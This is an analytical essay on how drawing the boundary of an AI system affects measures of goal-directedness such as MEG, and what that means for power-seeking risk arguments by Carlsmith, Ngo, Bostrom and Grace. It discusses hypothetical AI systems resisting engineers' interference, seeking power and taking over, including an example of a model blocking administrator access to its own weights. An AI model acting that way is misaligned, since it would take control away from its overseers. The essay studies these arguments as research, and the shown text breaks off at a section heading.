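# Does the choice of boundary undermine goal-directedness as a premise of AI risk arguments?

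## Goal-directedness, boundaries and how the first is measured

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains or predicts a system's behaviour. A mouse that runs to the cheese wherever it lies shows a good deal of goal-directedness, while a pebble rolling down a slope shows little or none. Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous start from the claim that AI systems pursue goals. To judge how far a system pursues a goal, one must first decide what counts as the system, and with present-day AI there are usually several candidates.

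Suppose a company uses a language model to look after a server. An ordinary program sends the model a description of the server's state, runs any command in the model's reply, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. An administrator has decided which commands the program may run, a second program watches the logs, and an engineer can stop everything. One night the disk fills up, and twenty minutes later it has space again. Which part of this arrangement, or which combination of parts, cleared the disk?

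One answer is that the model did, which treats the program that runs the commands as part of the model's surroundings, like the server. But the model only produces text, so we could equally credit the model and the program together. The agent could also be the whole deployment, including the permissions, the log monitor and the engineer on call. The physical events are the same under every answer.

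The model is the trained network alone, which turns input into output. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. It can request a tool, but other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request. The harness gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Many people call it a scaffold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that joins them to the model. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the layer that runs the loop, but concedes that usage has not settled. The broad sense, in which the harness is all the software around the model, is enough for questions about boundaries.

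The deployed system is larger still, and includes the model, the harness, the permissions, the monitors and the people who run them. Much practical safety work happens at this level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access that its task requires), interruptibility and human oversight. A company can change all of these without modifying the trained network.

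The boundary separates the parts of a system that count as the agent from those that count as its environment. The difficulty of placing it is older than AI. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the world depending on what the person is doing. They argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. In their account, the boundary is one of several choices an observer makes before calling something an agent. Another is what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. They call the full set of choices the frame.

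People who work with AI draw the boundary of an AI system in different places. According to Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and the academic literature, and found that definitions often leave the border between an AI model and an AI system vague. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus further components, including an interface. This distinction mattered in a Chinese case over obscene output from a chat application called AlienChat. The court placed the fault with the application's developers rather than the underlying model, reasoning that the application's own components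 had elicited the behaviour.

### When a goal is worth attributing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing a goal to a thing is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. His is the most influential account of goal attribution in this literature.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) develops the idea using the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent who wants to predict its next move could in principle trace the electrical events inside it, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. The opponent could also take the design stance, which means studying the program and assuming that it runs as designed. Neither was practical with the best machines of the time. But the opponent could still work out which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional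 stance. People take it towards animals without thinking. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat on its left and cheese on its right can predict which way it will go without a theory of mouse brains.

One worry is that the method works too easily. Dennett raises this objection to his own view in *True Believers* (1981), using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and invented the belief and desire to fit. Attributing beliefs and desires to the chess computer, however, yields predictions that nobody could practically get another way.

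Dennett did not want this to be read as making goals depend on who is looking. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well the stance would work is a matter of fact. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that vastly superior Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, and so would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. Dennett answered that Martians who saw only the particles would miss something real. For example, they would not see that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and that the market will respond in much the same way to all of them. He also allowed that two rival interpretations of one person might work about equally well, and held that this, too, could be an objective fact about the person.

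Dennett's criterion assumes that the observer has already picked out an object whose behaviour needs predicting. This assumption causes no problems when the object is a mouse or a lectern.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the criterion into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices.

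The calculation needs a causal model, which consists of a set of variables, arrows showing which of them directly influence which, and probabilities for each variable's values given the variables that point to it. The running example is again a mouse. It starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right, and it can see which side the cheese is on. The variable $S$ records where the cheese is, $D$ records the mouse's move, and $T$ records whether the mouse gets the cheese. The causal model itself doesn't mark any of these as a choice or a goal, so the analyst adds that by hypothesis, naming $D$ as the decision variable, which is treated as the agent's choice, and $T$ as the target variable, which the agent may be steering.

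A goal then takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome: say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. What behaviour would this goal lead one to expect? One could expect perfect play, but then a clumsy mouse that plainly wants the cheese would count against the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that any policy can reach (a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each option in each situation), they take the most random policy that reaches it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options. The point of choosing it is to assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. From this collection they pick the policy that best predicts the observed behaviour, and from its score they subtract the score of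 a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. In symbols:

$$
\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\mathrm{maxent}}\in\,\Pi_{U}^{\mathrm{maxent}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\mathrm{maxent}}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_{D})-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]
$$

Here $\pi$ is the behaviour under study, $U$ is the utility function and $\Pi_{U}^{\mathrm{maxent}}$ is the set of most-random policies. $\mathrm{Pa}_{D}$ is whatever directly influences the decision (for the mouse, where the cheese is), and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

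A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy that earns 0.6 also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on, so in this simple case the best prediction matches the mouse exactly. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log ½, or about −0.69, for a uniform guess between the two options. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so its log-probability is 0 and the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.69 nats.

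A mouse that always walks left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. The hypothesis that it wants cheese therefore predicts its moves no better than chance, and the formula gives it 0. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always walks towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say that behaviour that does worse than chance could be given a negative score, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

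Often nobody knows which utility function to test. The analyst can instead specify just the target variable, compute the score for every utility function defined on it, and keep the highest score. This is easy for the mouse because there are only three kinds of utility function: those that favour cheese, those that favour its absence, and those indifferent between the two.

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the measure. One is that multiplying every utility by the same non-zero number, or adding a constant to each, leaves the score unchanged, because the set of most-random policies stays the same. An older formula from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour, lacks this property. With that formula, doubling the utilities changes the log-probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018.

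The score also ranges from zero, when a system chooses uniformly at random, to a maximum equal to the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A system reaches the maximum when its policy is uniquely the best (or uniquely the worst) for the goal. The maximum is log 2 for one choice between two options, which is the faultless mouse's score of 0.69, and about 13.9 for ten successive choices among four commands. A score therefore means little without the size of the decision problem.

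Finally, the score is zero for any target that the decision cannot affect. If the mouse's moves don't affect the weather, every policy earns the same expected utility from sunshine. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, so the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing sunshine predicts its moves no better than chance.

MEG can be thought of as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small simulated grid in which the agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff, and they varied the size of the area. The score was 37.8 with a goal of one square and between 16.8 and 21.4 with two, three or four squares, although each policy was optimal for its task. More policies do well when the goal area is large, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal-directed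 policy. A low score may also mean only that the analyst left out the variable that the system was steering. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) discusses MEG alongside a measure that first accounts for an agent's capabilities, and adds a search for signs of goals inside the network.

The mouse example seems easy to extend to a server. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) compares the two cases, replacing the mouse with a language model, the grid with a server, and the cheese with the goal of blocking administrator access to the model's own weights. For the company's full disk, the target variable could be the amount of free space on the server, which can differ from what the model writes about it. Anthropic makes the same distinction when testing agents. An agent may report that it has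 booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The decision variable is harder to identify. It could be the text that the model produces, the command that the harness extracts and runs, or the change that the permissions and the engineer allow. Each option sets a different boundary and can change the score. This is partly why some writers, including Rajcic and Søgaard, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. If they are right, arguments that infer danger from the goals of AI systems may lose a premise, unless those arguments only require that goal-directedness be high within some boundary, such as the one around a model and its tools.

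## Where AI risk arguments rely on goal-directedness

Some arguments that AI is dangerous don't attribute goals to it, so they don't depend on whether goal-directedness is an objective property.

Misuse is the clearest example of a risk that doesn't depend on the model having goals. If someone uses a model to prepare a cyberattack or design a bioweapon, the goal is that person's, and the model only has to be capable enough to help. Accidents don't depend on the model having goals either. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares ordinary technological failures to plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. The damage can be huge, but nuclear contamination does not try to spread or to frustrate the people cleaning it up. A system that has the goal its designers intended can also fail through incompetence, as when a trading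 system tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a stock.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a third argument, that humans could gradually lose their influence. It holds that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Firms therefore need people as workers and customers, while governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less power as consumers and become less important as taxpayers. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. Economic power also brings political influence,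 which makes the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end with people permanently unable to command resources or influence events.

Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift can occur even while each AI system does what its local instructions require, so no AI system has to want it. They expect AI to follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do, but this takes only competence at assigned tasks. In one of their more extreme scenarios, the state, rather than an AI system, pursues an end of its own by optimising for its own persistence and power.

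Later work has kept goals out of this argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that no single agent causes, and places much of the remedy in how society absorbs AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, noting that such accounts combine uninterrupted technological progress with a gradual loss of human power. Someone could dispute either part without taking a view on whether AI has goals.

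An argument can also depend on goals without mentioning them. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc sets out a two-premise argument from *AI Survival Stories*: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions a goal, but the second doesn't explain why powerful systems would destroy humanity. Carlsmith considers making the case for AI risk without agency and objectives, and finds that it would then need some other reason to expect catastrophic behaviour. The best reason he knows of is that agents with objectives tend to find power useful.

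### From planning to power

When these arguments do rely on goals, they may need any of four properties, which the server from the earlier example can illustrate.

- **Steering outcomes:** the disk ends up with free space whatever filled it.
- **Planning on a model of the world:** the agent works out in advance that deleting old logs would free space, and deletes them for that reason.
- **Keeping a goal across contexts:** the agent still pursues free space next week, or on an unfamiliar server.
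- **Resisting interference:** when the engineer tries to stop the clean-up, the agent works around her.

A system could have one of these without the others. For example, a script that deletes the oldest logs whenever the disk is nearly full steers an outcome but does not plan.

Carlsmith's report is the most explicit about what it requires. It makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems with three properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness), at a feasible cost.
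2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and do great damage (he suggests over a trillion dollars in total).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
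6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim is conditional on the ones before it. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5% that all the claims are true, and in 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to work out how to achieve an objective, and then acting on the plan. A system has strategic awareness if its model represents reasonably well what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business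 plan on request counts as a planner only if it chooses its output in order to bring something about.

The definition of planning is undemanding in other ways. Like Dennett, Carlsmith requires only that a system be close enough to a planner to justify treating it as one when predicting its behaviour. The system doesn't have to represent its objectives explicitly, maximise a utility function, or keep the same objectives across circumstances. He excludes thermostats and forest fires because he thinks they do nothing close enough to planning.

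The third and fourth claims link planning to seeking power. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it pursues a faulty objective and supplies only one. This is harmful, but the system has not sought power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to calculate better routes to the town it supplies, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it from the grid.

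Carlsmith expects a system to go from the first kind of behaviour to the second because power is useful for almost any objective, nearly by definition, and a strategically aware planner can notice this. He calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence and treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce planners that never consider seizing power, even when it would serve their objectives. He suspects that this would be hard to arrange, since such a planner would have to keep overlooking something that is plain from its own model of the world. Carlsmith thus predicts that the dangerous system will resist interference, rather than making resistance part of its definition.

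Carlsmith also sketches a version that relies less on planning. Suppose a system promotes some outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances, and we have reason to expect it to do the same in a new situation where gaining power would promote that outcome. We should then expect the system to gain power there. This version requires steering and a goal that carries over to new contexts, but it doesn't depend on any particular process inside the system. Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger when it includes planning. If developers have selected for systems that produce the outcome without visibly seeking power, a system's past behaviour is weaker evidence that it will seek power later.

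In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith conceded that his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague, and specified what an AI needs in order to seek power in the worrying way. It must be able to plan, its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. The plans it considers must include some that involve seizing power. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. Finally, seizing power must look better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares this last condition to an employee's decision whether to steal from her company. She may want the money but still not steal it because she likes her job, dislikes lying or fears getting caught.

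The 2021 report attributes these properties to a "system", which need not be a single network. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with several components. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the components is trying to make the company money within the law, but together they form a planner with that objective. The 2025 essay likewise applies the argument to an agent made of AI modules "as a whole", though not to one with people as significant parts. When he counts AIs, however, Carlsmith treats each copy of a set of trained weights as a single AI, and expects this rule to have some odd results. The boundary of the planner can therefore differ from the boundary of what he counts as one AI.

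### Ngo's six traits and the older argument

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might gain too much power over people. It could seek power as a means to something else, seek power for its own sake, or gain power without aiming at it, for instance because people handed it over. Ngo concentrates on the first. One of his four premises, as *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes it, is that very intelligent AIs "will be autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals".

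He breaks this kind of agency into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** effects that are distant in space or time influence its choices.
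- **Coherence:** it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

This list is more demanding than Carlsmith's of 2021. Of the four properties, it requires steering, planning, and a goal that the system keeps as circumstances change. It leaves out resistance to interference, which Ngo expects to follow if the goals are large enough for self-preservation to help. An AI with all six traits might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

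Ngo distinguishes an agent's own goals from what its designers selected it to do well. In his example, a program might trade shares very successfully without understanding how this affects society, and could gain power without having power as a goal. He also doubts that Dennett's criterion is enough for predicting advanced AI, because it works only if we already have some idea of the goals a system is likely to have. He therefore looks for goal-directedness in how a system thinks, whereas a measure like MEG is based only on its behaviour.

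Ngo mostly discusses a single trained agent, but he sees no reason why the traits must all be in one neural network. A group of specialised AIs could be much more agentic than any of its members, especially if their training rewarded cooperation. If it rewarded competition, the members might work against each other and the group would lack coherence.

Both writers build on an older argument. Nick Bostrom (2014), following Steve Omohundro (2008), listed instrumental goals that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. If an agent has a final goal and can work out what would serve it, the argument goes, it will preserve that goal and resist interference. The argument refers only to "an agent", which could be a network, a network with its tools or an entire organisation.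 On its own, it shows only that power would be useful. Ngo points out that it leads to danger only for agents that actually identify and pursue such means, even to extremes.

The table compares the arguments. "Predicted" means that the argument derives the property from its other premises.

| Argument | Steering outcomes | Planning on a world model | Keeping a goal across contexts | Resisting interference | Thing that has the properties |
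|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, main version | needed | needed | needed for as long as the plan takes | predicted | an AI system, possibly with several components |
| Carlsmith, behavioural version | needed | not needed | needed | predicted | a system |
| Ngo | needed | needed | needed | predicted | one trained agent or a group |
| Omohundro and Bostrom | needed | needed | predicted | predicted | an agent of no stated kind |
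| Two-premise argument in Svarc | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | "AI systems" |
| Gradual loss of influence (Kulveit and colleagues) | only in assigned tasks | not needed | not needed | not needed | economies, cultures and states carry the risk |
| Misuse | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | the human user has the goal |
| Accidents | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | none |

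### How much goal-directedness does the danger require?

Grace (2022) accepts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that there are pressures towards goal-directed AI. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, and training may produce them by accident. A system with inconsistent preferences also has reason to make them consistent, according to coherence arguments. Grace objects that these pressures may not produce the kind or degree of goal-directedness that would be dangerous.

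Grace thinks the dangerous kind of goal-directedness is utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. But true maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it, some by a long way. Grace imagines a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A cleverer device might also operate the windows. The system at the far end keeps the room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, funding research and founding a mining empire.

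Grace thinks many useful systems could fall well short of that end. A household robot might run on a vast number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep the house tidy. It doesn't search for new ways to keep the house tidy, so we shouldn't expect it to find any, or to succeed reliably somewhere unfamiliar. In its usual surroundings, though, it could score as high on MEG as a robot that plans, because MEG depends only on behavior. Grace also describes AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but do not invent technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because they were not designed to behave that way.

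Even if goal-directedness varies along a single scale, the pressures towards it are finite, and disaster requires a particular amount of it. A rock has too little, and she grants that a perfect maximiser might have enough. We don't know where between them the danger begins or how strong the pressures are, so we can't tell whether those pressures will produce systems goal-directed enough to cause disaster. Market pressure might even favour less goal-directedness, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She still expects companies to choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

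Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, hold that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear with a slight change to the risk argument. They have a good case on utility maximisation, because Carlsmith's argument explicitly avoids assuming it. His argument requires a system that plans towards objectives and understands how power would help it. Grace's Walmart systems already make strategic plans, so they meet much of that description.

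The best reply to her doubts about the pressures is that developers are aiming at these properties directly. Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay that a good AI employee has to plan, stick to the plan and care about results in the world, or it could not complete a week-long coding project or run a company. He thinks existing agents already do these things, at least weakly. Since companies are trying to build goal-directed systems, it matters less whether coherence arguments or accidents of training would produce them.

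But Grace is right that evidence of some goal-directedness does not show that AI will be goal-directed enough to be dangerous, and the reply does not show this either. The Walmart systems differ from Carlsmith's dangerous agent mainly in that they never consider extreme plans, and he agrees that this matters. He is also unsure how far ahead commercial AI will need to look, since many useful tasks are short, and he finds it much less clear that seizing power would be worth it to the AI than that AI will plan.

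The amount of goal-directedness required probably also depends on the opportunities a system has. Carlsmith notes that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Similarly, an AI that could take over easily and by many routes would need only a slight preference for the result, whereas one facing strong safeguards would need to value its goal enough to risk failure. Both would have to plan, but an AI with less access would need to be more ambitious and persistent.

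## How the score changes when the boundary moves

MEG can give very different values for the same physical events, depending on whether the boundary includes only the model or also part of its harness. A small version of the server example shows this.

Suppose the server has failed and one of two commands will restore it, each equally likely to be the right one. The model proposes a command based on a description of the fault, and the proposal is right with probability 0.6. The harness queries the model three times, and the answers are independent. A checker in the harness then tests the proposals on a copy of the server and sends a right one, if any, to the real server. If all three are wrong, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, it sends the wrong command. The server therefore recovers with probability 0.936.

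The target variable is whether the server recovers. With the boundary around the model, the checker belongs to the environment, and the decision variable is the set of three proposals. This set has eight possible values, seven of which contain at least one right command. A model that picked among the eight at random would restore the server with probability 7/8.

The most random policy that restores the server with probability 0.936 shares that probability equally among the seven successful combinations and gives 0.064 to the failure. A uniform guess gives each combination 1/8. The two predictions for success are therefore 0.936 and 0.875, and for failure they are 0.064 and 0.125:

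$$
\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{model}} = 0.936\,\ln\frac{0.936}{0.875}+0.064\,\ln\frac{0.064}{0.125}\approx 0.020 \text{ nats}
$$

Now draw the boundary around the model and the checker together. The decision variable becomes the command that reaches the server. It has only two values, and a random choice is right half the time:

$$
\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{model and checker}} = 0.936\,\ln\frac{0.936}{0.5}+0.064\,\ln\frac{0.064}{0.5}\approx 0.455 \text{ nats}
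$$

The server, the model and the checker all behave as before, but the score is more than twenty times higher because the two calculations compare the system with different kinds of random behaviour. When the checker is part of the environment, even random proposals usually restore the server, so a recovery is weak evidence of what the model was steering towards. When the checker is part of the agent, its sorting of good commands from bad counts as part of the agent's choice.

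The maximum score depends on the number of options, but rescaling the scores doesn't remove the gap, whichever maximum we use. A model whose proposals always restored the server would score ln(8/7), about 0.134, and a model and checker that always restored it would score ln 2, about 0.693. The two scores are 15% and 66% of these values. The general maximum that MacDermott and colleagues proved is higher for the model, at ln 8, or about 2.08. Only one of the eight combinations fails, so a model that always failed would be perfectly predictable, and the unsigned measure would give it this maximum score. The model's actual score is only 1% of that maximum.

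### One decision or three

Even with the boundary drawn around the model, there is more than one way to count the decisions. The calculation treated the three proposals as a single decision with eight values, but they could also be treated as three decisions with two values each. The score would then be 3 × (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8), or about 0.060 nats.

The scores differ because the two descriptions allow different policies. A single decision can coordinate the proposals, so the most random successful policy makes three right proposals no more likely than one right and two wrong. This does not match the real model, which is right 60% of the time on each proposal. Three independent decisions cannot be coordinated, so the most random policy with the same success rate is right 60% of the time on each proposal, as the model is.

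The choice matters more as the harness asks for more proposals. The table gives the scores for three proposals and for ten.

| What counts as the decision | Three proposals | Ten proposals |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's proposals, as one decision | 0.020 | 0.0006 |
| Each of the model's proposals, as a separate decision | 0.060 | 0.201 |
| The command that the checker sends to the server | 0.455 | 0.692 |

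With ten proposals, the server almost always recovers, and the model and checker together score very close to the maximum of 0.693. But random proposals would also succeed more than 99.9% of the time, so the model's proposals, treated as one decision, score close to zero. Raising the number of proposals from three to ten therefore makes the arrangement more goal-directed if we draw the boundary around the model and checker, but less so if we draw it around the model's proposals. Since one score rises while the other falls, no fixed factor can convert between them.

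*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness differently from MEG, as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. The score is the system's actual improvement over random choice, divided by the largest improvement its capabilities allow. A system that performs as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, even if that performance is poor.

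Their measure removes the gap between the two scores in the special case where the model performs as well as it can. If its best is to propose the right command 60% of the time, it scores 1 under either boundary. But suppose it could be right 80% of the time and is still right only 60% of the time. At 80%, the server would recover with probability 0.992. The score is then (0.936 − 0.875) / (0.992 − 0.875), or 0.52, for the model alone, and (0.936 − 0.5) / (0.992 − 0.5), or 0.89, for the model and checker together. The same shortfall in the model's performance therefore lowers the score much more when the boundary excludes the checker.

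In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models, mostly from 2024, and found this kind of shortfall in most of them. They asked the models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. The two newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came closest to using their full capabilities. Everitt and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the language models, although they ran the models as interactive agents using LangChain, software for building harnesses. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that a pre-processing step can belong to either the agent or the environment, and that basic quantities change depending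 on which one it is assigned to.

### Choosing the target

MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables as one limitation of their measure. The choice of target variable can affect the score as much as the choice of decision variable.

At one extreme, the target is the system's own actions. If the analyst allows a rich enough set of utility functions, one of them will reward only what the system does, so any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. A language model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt would count as perfectly directed at producing that reply. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on its text output would not be very insightful, so they choose targets that exclude the system's own actions, such as the state of the server.

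This solution also depends on the boundary. If the boundary encloses only the model, the command that reaches the server is an event in the environment, and we can sensibly ask whether the model steers it. If the boundary also encloses the checker, the command is the system's own action, so it is a trivial target.

At the other extreme, the analyst leaves out the variable the system is steering. Suppose one of the two commands deletes the server's backup, and a different model always proposes the one that keeps it. That command is right half the time, so the model scores 0 for restoring the server and the maximum for keeping the backup. An analyst who never thought of the backup would conclude that the model was not pursuing anything.

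A target can also be too narrow because it omits the instruction. A model might start the server when asked to start it and stop it when asked to stop it, with the two requests equally common. Neither "running" nor "stopped" predicts its behaviour better than chance, so the model scores 0 if the target is the server's state alone, but gets the maximum score if the target also includes the request. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction when a system takes its goal from one.

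In their experiments on a small grid with a cliff, a policy that was optimal apart from a random move 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the environment's actual reward. When they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over positions that best explained the same moves, the score rose to 26.1. With larger goal areas, the score for the actual reward dropped, but the score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained it better.

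MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant target only through some nearer variables, it scores at least as high for the nearer variables as for the distant target. For example, an agent that can affect the state of the server next week only through its state tomorrow must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. An analyst who doesn't know how far ahead a system is aiming can therefore look for evidence of goal-directedness in the nearer variables.

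MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, so the 0.020 for the model's proposals means that the server's recovery provides little evidence of the model's goal when a checker stands between the proposals and the server. The model could still have the server's recovery as its goal despite the low score.

### Decisions and utilities in *Discovering Agents*

MEG relies on the analyst to say which variable is the decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes finding the decisions by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

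Their example is a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and usually finds the cheese on the right. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left and give the mouse a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not adapt in this way, because it will not grow if the pipe gets wider.

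Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. For every ordinary variable, such as the mouse's move, they add a second variable describing the rule that produces it. They then change the rules one at a time and see which other rules respond. A variable counts as a decision if its rule responds to changes downstream, but stops responding once the variable no longer has any effects. The mouse's move passes this test because the mouse has no reason to adapt if moving makes no difference. A variable counts as a utility if the decision rule still responds to changes in how that variable comes about, even when nothing further depends on it. Getting the cheese passes this test, but the mouse's position fails because the mouse stops caring where it is if position no longer affects the cheese.

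The procedure finds decisions and utilities only among the variables it starts with. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct. If a modeller includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is a utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the finished thermometer becomes the decision, because it responds to the choice of scale. If the modeller instead leaves out the correctness of the reading, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer chose the blueprint to get that thermometer.

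All three are reasonable descriptions of the same object. If a causal model omits the real decision, the variables that the decision directly affects are labelled as decisions instead, and if it omits the real utility, the variables that directly affect the utility are labelled as utilities. In the server example, if the model's proposals are the real decision, omitting them moves the decision label to the command that reaches the server. This has the same effect as moving the boundary outwards to include the checker.

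Separating ordinary variables from rules is also a modelling choice. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model of the same mouse can include or leave out the extra variables for rules, and that the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. MEG gives the same score for both models.

The number of agents can change too. One common design in reinforcement learning has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed causal model, Kenton and colleagues find two agents: the actor tries to choose the actions the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to make its estimates accurate. In a coarser model that leaves out the estimates, they find a single agent that tries to get reward. They accept both descriptions but reject a third, which treats the critic as an agent and the actor as part of the environment.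 That description implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, when in fact it is trying to influence both. So several descriptions can be accurate, but a mistaken one could hide the incentives that a safety analysis is meant to find.

### The thermostat and its designers

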